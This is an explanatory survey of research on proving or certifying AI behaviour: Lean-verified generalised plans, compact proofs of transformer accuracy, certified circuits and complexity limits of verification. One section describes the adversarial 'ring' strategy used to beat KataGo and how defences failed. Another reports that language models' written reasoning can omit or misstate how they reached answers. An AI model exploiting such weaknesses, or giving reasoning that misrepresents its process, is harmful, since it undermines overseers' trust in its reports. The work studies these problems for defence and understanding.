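*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has to tighten two loose nuts at a gate. A one-way path leads from a shed to the gate through two places, each with one spanner, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A valid plan has seven actions: walk, pick up, walk, pick up, walk, tighten, tighten. If there were a third nut, this plan would leave it loose. The general strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different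 one for each nut.

Such a strategy is a *generalised plan*. According to *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (2023), it solves a set of problems if running it on each problem produces a valid plan for that problem. The paper's example is a fixed series of comparisons that sorts any list of six items. This is more general than the Hanoi list but less general than the Hanoi rule, because it covers all 720 orders of six different items but no list of seven.

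Nobody can run a plan on every problem in a very large or infinite set, so its success has to be shown another way. For a plan that takes the form of a policy, *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states that the policy solves the whole set exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. Roughly, closed means that it always has a next action until it reaches the goal, safe means that it never enters a state from which it cannot reach the goal, and acyclic means that it never returns to a state it has left. Bob's strategy meets these conditions as long as there are enough spanners. He always has something to do until the last nut is tight, he never walks past a spanner he might need, and he cannot go back.

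The argument is short here, but it may not be for other generalised plans. *AI Planning* (2024) notes that even relatively simple ways of writing such plans can express any computer program, so it is generally difficult to tell whether a given plan will finish and reach its goal. In practice, researchers often tested the plan on a sample of problems. In earlier work led by Stein, a language model wrote and debugged generalised plans as Python programs, which solved every test problem in 14 domains (a domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of actions). The researchers had to analyse the programs by hand to find out whether they would also solve every other problem in those domains.

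The new work automates that step. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the plan in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and then writes a proof of the following statement:

for every start s and goal g that meet the constraints, the plan's actions can all be carried out from s, and they end in a state where g holds

Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows, so nobody has to trust the language model. Stein and colleagues obtained a plan and an accepted proof in 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic methods had managed only simple cases, such as deliveries with a single vehicle. A correct plan may still exist for the remaining domain, even though the proof is missing.

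The theorem covers only problems that meet the constraints, and people have to write those constraints. The standard planning language cannot express which problems belong to a family, so researchers have usually left this to the program that generates the test problems. The one-way path in Bob's case comes from such a generator. If the path could fork, with spanners on both branches, the strategy would no longer be enough and the proof wouldn't apply. The theorem is also limited to the program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, so a plan requested directly from the model has no such guarantee.

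### The strategy that beats KataGo

A strategy for a game has to work against whatever the opponent does. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

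KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*. With no search, the adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that the researchers had modified to resist an earlier trick, which made it pass too soon. Against the ordinary KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays well above human strength. More search lowered the win rate, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each setting. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

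The adversary nevertheless plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

One such game refutes the claim that KataGo always wins, which no number of victories could have proved. Anyone can replay the game to check. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The adversary's perfect record doesn't prove that it always wins either, since a program that loses 3 games in every 1,000 would still win 1,048 in a row about 4% of the time. The record also doesn't show how the adversary would do against other opponents.

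How well the strategy transfers depends on what is reused. When Wang, Gleave and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It chose its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, so it often mispredicted the other programs' replies. These win rates are remarkable for such a weak player, but far below its 97% against KataGo.

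A person who understood the idea did much better. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the ring strategy against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. Like the recursive rule for Hanoi, the strategy gives the player a goal, and the individual moves depend on the position on the board.

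Defenders could stop a particular attacker but not the ring strategy itself. From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new networks, except in occasional games when the networks used hardly any search. But after further training, the adversary beat one of these networks in 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring.

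Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, and also tested two other defences. In the first, defender and attacker took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The second was a vision transformer, trained from scratch to roughly the level of the best human players. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may have learned a way of judging groups of stones that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might not have the problem.

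| Defended program | Visits per move | Games lost to a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first of these attacks does worse when KataGo searches more. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Defence also made attacks need more computing power in some cases. An adversary trained from an early starting point against the defender produced by the arms race won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

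The vision transformer's losses are evidence that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining candidate, but they do not rule out that a deeper transformer or some other design would help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports partial success with a network that combines convolution with a transformer, which reduced an adversary program's "attack probability" from 70.44% to 23.91%. The evidence from the other defences suggests that an adversary trained specifically against this network would be a harder test.

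A claim that a defence works covers every possible attacker, so it has the same weakness as the claim that KataGo always wins. Defeating all the known attackers doesn't establish it, and a single new one can refute it. To people, the attacks in the table look like small variations on one idea, and an amateur can easily learn to avoid them all, but the defended networks evidently learned something narrower.

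### Reasoning text as a strategy

Many language models now write out a line of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, copied chains of thought between five open models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights to see whether the receiving model would reach the same answer as the model that wrote them. They first had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer. They then inserted the rest where the receiving model would normally do its own reasoning, so that it only had to answer.

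One test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. Different models gave the same answer 25% of the time in the baseline condition and up to 66% of the time when they shared a chain of thought. The other test gave the models five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the instruction that connects them. Agreement rose less, from 54% to 62%, but this score measures how similar two instructions are, so it is not directly comparable with the MedCalc-Bench figures.

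Some of the shared text came from an *ensemble*, where several models each propose short next sentences and another model picks the one it scores as least surprising. The table shows how many of the 100 medical questions each model got right with each text.

| Source of the reasoning text | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
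| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The model itself | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| Best ensemble | 39 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |

Accuracy rose much less than agreement, and mostly for the two weakest models. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points for one model could easily be chance. But a poor text clearly lowered accuracy when GPT-OSS used Nemotron's reasoning, with which it got 24 questions right, compared with 43 with its own.

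The models must have agreed on many wrong answers. No model got more than 45 questions right with any text in the study, so two models can have agreed on the correct answer at most 45% of the time. If they agreed 66% of the time, at least 21% of the comparisons were between identical wrong answers. So even when a chain of thought leads five models to the same clinical value, that value may be wrong.

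Training can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models further on the medical questions, rewarding correct answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreement among the five models that received its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

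People may not notice the difference either. In a small study, 15 computing and healthcare researchers rated chains of thought for clarity and ease of following. Their ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than accuracy, although the comparison covered only four ways of producing the text. Pal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bhambri and colleagues in which users did not necessarily rank accurate reasoning higher.

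This experiment replaces the second model's own reasoning with the text on the same problem, so it tests whether the reasoning carries over to other models. It is like giving the seven Hanoi moves to another player with three disks, and it doesn't test whether the reasoning would help with a different problem. Deleting explicit answers also doesn't fully settle what carried over, because a text that sets out every number and stops just before the final sum leaves the second model little to do except add.

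Whether the text is what produced the first model's answer is a separate question. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model really reached its answer, which is not the same as the faithfulness score of a circuit. The table gives two pieces of evidence. Since Nemotron's text made GPT-OSS do so much worse, a model's answer clearly depends on the text placed in front of it. But GPT-OSS did as well with no reasoning text as with its own, and the average for all five models fell only from 32 to 29 without it. Many of the right answers, then, did not need the reasoning that normally precedes them. (An empty reasoning section may not stop a model from doing some of the work in its answer, and similar averages can hide changes on individual questions.)

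Pal and colleagues summarise other research from 2025 showing that a model's written reasoning can fail to explain its answer. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning that models write may omit information they rely on, and Xiong and colleagues found that the final answer may not follow from the reasoning before it. Stechly and colleagues showed that models can solve problems even when the intermediate steps they write are invalid. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition, discussed earlier, is another example from the same year, although the model gave that account only after answering.

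Reasoning text is still useful for checking a single answer. A reader can redo the arithmetic in a clinical calculation line by line and confirm the result, whether or not the model used that reasoning to reach it. But to predict how the model will handle the next patient, the reader also needs evidence that the model follows the method described in the text.

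## Can an explanation be turned into a proof that the model succeeds?

The Lean proofs for planning problems are about programs that a language model wrote. A trained network is a program too, so people can also prove things about it. The simplest proof that it succeeds is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers, but this is rarely feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for *compact proofs*, which use a mechanistic account of the network to guarantee a level of accuracy with less work than running every input. If the account shows which inputs the network handles in the same way, one calculation can cover many of them at once.

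### What the proof consists of

The verifier in this method is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues built the explanation into the program, which they call C, and proved by hand that its result is never too high:

for every network M of the given design, C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running C on the weights of one network completes the proof for that network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps in this run. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross explained that only the work of checking counts towards the length. The time people spend studying the network doesn't count, just as the time someone took to find the factors of 8,051 doesn't add to the work of checking them.

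A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the inequality for every network, but researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because it is useless. Without an explanation, we can still run the network on half the inputs and, if it gets them all right, conclude that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation helps only if it leads to a better bound than this for the same amount of work.

### The largest of four numbers

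Gross and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP. Each network reads K numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. With K = 4 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough that the team could run them all and compare the bounds with the actual accuracy. They trained 151 of these networks from different seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

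The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the input 10, 50, 30, 20 almost all the attention goes to 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.014% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers.

The team's first shortcut works because attention blends the contributions of the numbers it reads. In the example, 10 and 30 could each pull the output away from 50, but a blend of the two cannot pull it further than the worse of them would alone. So if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20, it is also right on the original input. The proof then only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. For each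 combination, it assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

Shorter proofs handle only two of these numbers at a time. They group together all numbers far enough below the largest, and assume that each has the most harmful effect on the output that any of them could have. This works because the attention a number gets depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input.

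| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder approximation of the attention | about 2²¹ | 31.6% |

(The first figure may be too high. A forward pass through so small a network takes roughly 2¹⁶ operations, which would make the total about 2⁴⁰. The cubic proof would still be tens of thousands of times cheaper.)

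The cubic bound leaves about 787,000 inputs without a guarantee, but a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. So most of the difference between 95.3% and 100% comes from the looseness of the proof.

The averaging step shows how a proof can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the network. Suppose f equals y, a number between 0 and 10, and g is within 0.1 of −y. Their sum is never below −0.1. Bounding them separately gives 0 for f and −10.1 for g, a total of −10.1, because f is smallest when y is 0 and g is smallest when y is 10. Moving the average of g, which is −y, into the first part before taking the bounds gives 0 and −0.1, which add up to the correct minimum. In the networks, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation. It works only if someone knows which parts of the network vary together and which hardly vary at all.

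Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Two are the brute-force and cubic proofs, and the other 100 are versions of the sub-cubic proof that combine different shortcuts.

### What carries over to another network

The inequality holds for any weights, so bounding the accuracy of a network trained from another seed only requires running C on its weights. But each run proves a bound only for those weights, and the same strategy can give a much weaker bound for one network than for another. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.9 percentage points for the cubic bound and 8 points for the sub-cubic bound without the averaging step.

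The team worked out the mechanism in one network and then used summary measurements to confirm that the other 150 behaved similarly. A network that found the largest number by a different mechanism could get a bound near zero even if all its answers were right. A low bound can therefore mean that the network performs badly, that it works differently, or that the proof is too crude.

Gross and colleagues also tested another 604 networks with varying K, and report that their proofs transferred across four values of K. Each value needs its own trained networks and its own runs of C, so this result is weaker than the proof by induction for the Tower of Hanoi, which covers every number of disks at once. But the proofs save more computation as K grows. Each extra number multiplies the work of running every input by more than 64, and with 20 numbers there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁶ inputs. The computation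 needed for the cubic proof grows only with the square of K, so going from 4 to 20 numbers would take about 25 times as much, though the bound might no longer be good.

### Why faithful accounts give tighter bounds

A proof must assume that the parts of the network an explanation ignores take their worst possible values, which ordinary patching does not. The proof's lower bound on performance therefore stays high only if the ignored parts do little harm even at those values.

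The 151 networks gave Gross and colleagues a way to test this. How strongly each number attends to each other number forms a 64-by-64 table, and some of the proofs approximate this table by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varied between networks. Networks with a higher ratio, for which the approximation is more faithful, tended to have tighter bounds from the same type of proof. The clearest trend was

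(guaranteed accuracy) / (true accuracy) ≈ 0.44 + 0.0002 × ratio

A ratio of 500 predicts that the proof will guarantee 54% of the true accuracy, and 750 predicts 59%. The ratio explained 41% of the variation for this type of proof, so other differences between networks also mattered.

Writing the proofs also showed where the team's understanding was incomplete. They knew that the head copies numbers but not how its matrices combine to do so. They found no computationally efficient way to bound that part, so they had to multiply the matrices out.

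The worst problem was that small errors accumulated. The attention table is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table by one pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, and each error would also be small. But a proof that doesn't account for how these errors combine must allow for the worst case, where they all act in the most harmful direction. The resulting upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

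For example, if a thousand unrelated errors of 0.01 are each positive or negative at random, they typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 10. Multiplying out the matrices would give the actual error, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, and suspect there is often no short reason why they cancel.

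### Choosing between accounts of the same network

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies compact proofs to the dispute described earlier, about whether networks that combine two shuffles of five cards multiply matrices or rely on cosets. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs.

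Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The network represents shuffles by how they rearrange a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. One consequence is a symmetry. Write x ⋆ y for the combination of shuffles x and y, and x⁻¹ for the shuffle that undoes x. The score that an idealised version of the network gives to an answer z depends only on

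x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹

When z is the right answer, x ⋆ y, this is always the shuffle that leaves the cards where they are. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 scores in a different order, and the right answer always gets the same score. So if the idealised network is right on one pair, it is right on all 14,400 pairs.

The verifier uses this in four steps:

1. It builds the idealised network from the weights and the explanation.
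2. It runs the idealised network once to find the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones for each pair of inputs.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The verifier is sound even when the explanation is false. A bad explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the limit in step 3 is large and the bound is low.

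The team trained 100 networks from different random starting points. The bound was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The saving is modest but should grow for larger groups, because the proof's running time rises with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for running every input.

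Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a good bound and found that many departed from the explanation in one of two ways. Some, for example, lacked part of the set of neurons that the symmetry requires. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average bound of 91.7%. The explanation therefore holds for only about half of the networks trained with the same recipe, which the team discovered by investigating the failed proofs.

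The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, but this does not refute it. All the networks had the properties that both earlier accounts describe, and Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound as only weak evidence against it. They found the reverse for experiments on activations. The earlier team had supported the coset account with a series of such experiments, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account cannot be true, the results still pointed towards it.

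### Circuits with certificates

Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with its full network within a stated region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount. Earlier sections described circuits that matched a network on the examples used to find them but not on others. These proofs rule out such mismatches within the region, which sampling cannot do because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

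Existing verification software checks a single network, but this claim is about two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of it into one network, with everything outside the circuit in the copy held at fixed values. Both parts receive the same input, and the software checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in the region. If it can rule this out, the circuit is certified for that region.

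A variant of the doubled network tests the circuit under a range of patched values. The circuit gets one input and the full network gets another, and the components outside the circuit take the values they have in the full network. The software lets the second input range over the whole region. If the circuit passes, its output stays close to the network's original answer whichever of these values are patched in.

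The team also offers four guarantees about size, which the toy XOR network from earlier can illustrate:

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | v₁ to v₆, although v₆ could go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
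| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Weaker guarantees need fewer checks. A binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit, while finding a locally minimal one can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components. Deleting components one at a time can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary, because adding a component to a working circuit can break it. This happened in the XOR network, where v₁ works alone but not together with v₂.

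Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must pass the input test and the patched-value test at once, and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations that the components can reach separately must count as reachable together. A single pass of deletions then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for small groups of components from which every working circuit needs at least one. No working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of each group. In some runs, the simple deletion search found a circuit of this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

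The experiments used small image classifiers like those in an annual competition for verification software. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns. The table compares certified circuits with circuits that the team checked only on sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Components, sampled / certified | Time in seconds, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
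|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (images for aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region, which certification guarantees. They needed only one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits were often nearly right but lacked important components. Each certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one. In the test with patched values, between a third and two thirds of the circuits found by ordinary patching held throughout the region, and certification took up to 90 minutes.

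These certificates prove much less than the bounds for the largest of four numbers. They cover only inputs close to chosen images, and they don't prove that the answers are right. If the network misreads a traffic sign, a certified circuit will give nearly the same scores and probably make the same mistake.

### Can proofs reach large networks?

Hadad and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger networks as verification software improves, though they say today's software is limited for state-of-the-art models. The main obstacle to compact proofs has been that someone has to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task.

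*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way around this. A crosscoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations in many layers of a model from one shared set of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the model's performance on a given dataset. It limits the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ (stretch × error after the previous layer) + new error in this layer

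A layer's stretch is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer had a stretch of 3, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even if the layers added no new errors.

The recipe introduces new errors because it treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of what reached a neuron. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this to 80% but made the reconstruction error 20% larger. The recipe gives useful bounds for a single MLP layer, but its bounds are still vacuous for the whole model, which has only just over a quarter as many weights as GPT-2 small.

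Gross nevertheless told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He distinguishes noise that serves no purpose anywhere in the network from noise produced by circuits that do useful work on other inputs. Further training might suppress the first kind. The second kind can't simply be removed, so he suggests rearranging the network to make different circuits interfere with each other in a systematic way that a proof can bound with little computation.

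Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling as an open problem. They cite a 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, listed as forthcoming, on fine-tuning a network to match its interpretation. A proof obtained this way would apply only to the fine-tuned network. That is acceptable if people then use that network and it performs as well as the original, but the proof would not explain why the original succeeded.

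Statistical certificates avoid worst-case analysis and already work on language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) certifies how many attention heads a model needs for the Mary-and-John task by swapping activations between a limited number of prompts, with a 5% allowance for error. Such a certificate supports a claim about prompts like those tested, but could miss rare inputs on which the model fails.

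The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped fund the original work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two related reasons. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being explained. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π look random, for example, but nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of them.

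ARC illustrates this with an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later neuron. Researchers would normally accept this as an explanation of the later neuron. To prove it, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, and do the same for every other connection in the explanation.

The results so far fit ARC's view better than Gross's, at least for networks that nobody has modified to make proofs easier. Bounds were good for networks with one layer but vacuous for a small language model. Gross's proposals would change the networks, so the vacuous bounds don't count against them, but he hasn't yet shown that they work at scale. Even with better methods, a proof would need a precise definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for answering a question helpfully.

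ARC proposes estimating the errors instead of bounding them, assuming they are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. For the largest-of-K network, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. These estimates are not guarantees, and the assumption is least safe when an opponent is searching for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other, as the adversary did with KataGo.

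## How much harder is it to establish a claim for all inputs or all models than to check it for one?

Compact proofs have so far given good bounds only for tiny networks, but this may just be because the methods are new. Hardness results from complexity theory apply to every possible method, including those not yet invented, so they can show how the difficulty of establishing a claim changes when it is extended from one input to all inputs, and from one model to all models.

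Most of these results assume that P differs from NP, or something similar. They also concern whole families of questions. "Hard" here means that no single method quickly answers every question in the family, so a particular question may still be easy to answer.

### One input or every input

Testing a network on one input takes one run. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined what it takes to cover every input of a network made of *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total x if it is positive, and 0 otherwise:

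ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If we know which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard software can then quickly check whether any input that produces this on/off pattern breaks a given rule. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it. But deciding whether a violation exists is *NP-complete*, meaning that the problem is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for this problem would therefore solve all of them quickly, and P would equal NP. Deciding whether the network never breaks the rule is *coNP-complete*, which is defined the same way with coNP in place of NP.

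A standard construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and consider the condition "at least one of x, y and z is 1". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Writing 1 − x in place of x turns "x is 1" into "x is 0". A network can compute m such conditions side by side, add up the results and pass the total to one last neuron, ReLU(total − (m − 1)). This neuron outputs 1 if all m conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The claim "this network outputs 0 on every input" is then true exactly when no choice of inputs meets all the conditions. Deciding whether some choice meets them all is the *satisfiability* problem, or SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem. Anyone who could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve SAT. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

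Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful facts about real networks. They worked with 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They showed, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program decides whether a neuron is on or off only when it has to, and many neurons turned out not to matter. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

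Verification software has improved since then, and researchers compare it in an annual competition. Hadad and colleagues modelled their own image classifiers on the ones used there. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a typical task consists of one classifier, one image, a limit on how much the image may change, and a time limit. "Every input" here means every input close to that one image. Even so, they describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

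The scoring rules show the difference between NP and coNP in practice. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers generally don't know the right verdicts in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that reports no violation doesn't have to supply anything, so if it is wrong and no competitor finds the offending input, it keeps its points.

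### Explaining one answer or every answer

A claim about an explanation can be even harder to establish, because someone has to find the explanation as well as check it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain neuron layers like the MLP layers inside a transformer. They call a circuit *sufficient* if it still gives the full network's output after the rest of the network is removed. The problem is to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons.

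Deciding whether a suitable circuit exists for one input is NP-complete. One run confirms that a proposed circuit works, but there are enormously many possible circuits. The claim for all inputs has the form "there is a circuit such that, for all inputs, its output agrees with the full network's". Even a correct circuit is then hard to confirm, because you have to show that it never disagrees with the full network.

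Complexity theorists sort such claims into the *polynomial hierarchy* by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. NP ("there is") and coNP ("for all") make up the first level. The second level contains Σ₂ᵖ, for claims of the form "there is … for all", and Π₂ᵖ, for claims of the form "for all … there is". Most theorists expect each level to contain problems harder than any in the level below. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit that works for every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in that class.

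This difference matters in practice because SAT solvers often work well, even though SAT is hard in theory. Researchers can translate the one-input problem into SAT and use these solvers. The every-input problem has no quick translation into SAT unless the first two levels of the hierarchy turn out to be the same. The problem stays hard even for shallow networks, and even if researchers accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

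A weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is much easier because the circuit needs only one neuron that it cannot do without. Suppose we remove a network's neurons one at a time until none are left. The output is right at the start and, in general, wrong at the end, so at least one removal must have changed it. We can find such a removal by testing the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains a change, and so on. Even with a million neurons, this takes only about 20 runs. The method works for one input, but whether an equally fast one exists for all inputs at once is an open problem.

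Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automatic circuit searches. A search that deletes one component at a time is quick, so it probably can't solve the hard problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look faithful on the examples used to find them and then fail on others.

An explanation can also name features of the input instead of parts of the network. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses an AI system to reject papers. The editor tells one author that the system rejected the paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is enough for rejection regardless of everything else in the paper. This explains a single decision, but it is also a claim about every paper with those two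 features.

Checking such an explanation is therefore coNP-complete for neural networks, even though the explanation covers only one answer. Deciding whether some set of at most k features fixes the answer is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For a *perceptron*, a network with just one neuron, both tasks are quick, because each feature adds a known amount to the total. To check an explanation, we set every feature it leaves out to the value that most favours the opposite answer and see whether the answer changes.

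### When the wider question is easier

Extending an explanation from many inputs to all inputs need not make the problem harder. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global versions of several kinds of explanation, with features that are each 0 or 1. The table combines its results for neural networks with those of Katz and colleagues and Adolfi and colleagues.

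| Question about a network | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey a given rule? | P | coNP-complete |
| Does changing this feature alone change the answer? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these features fix the answer? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features fix the answer? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

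In the last row, the question about all inputs is easier than the question about one. A single input can have a huge number of smallest sets that fix the output. For example, if a network outputs the majority of 21 votes and all the votes are "yes", any 11 of them fix the result, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11. In other networks, a search may have to look through many candidates to find even one smallest set.

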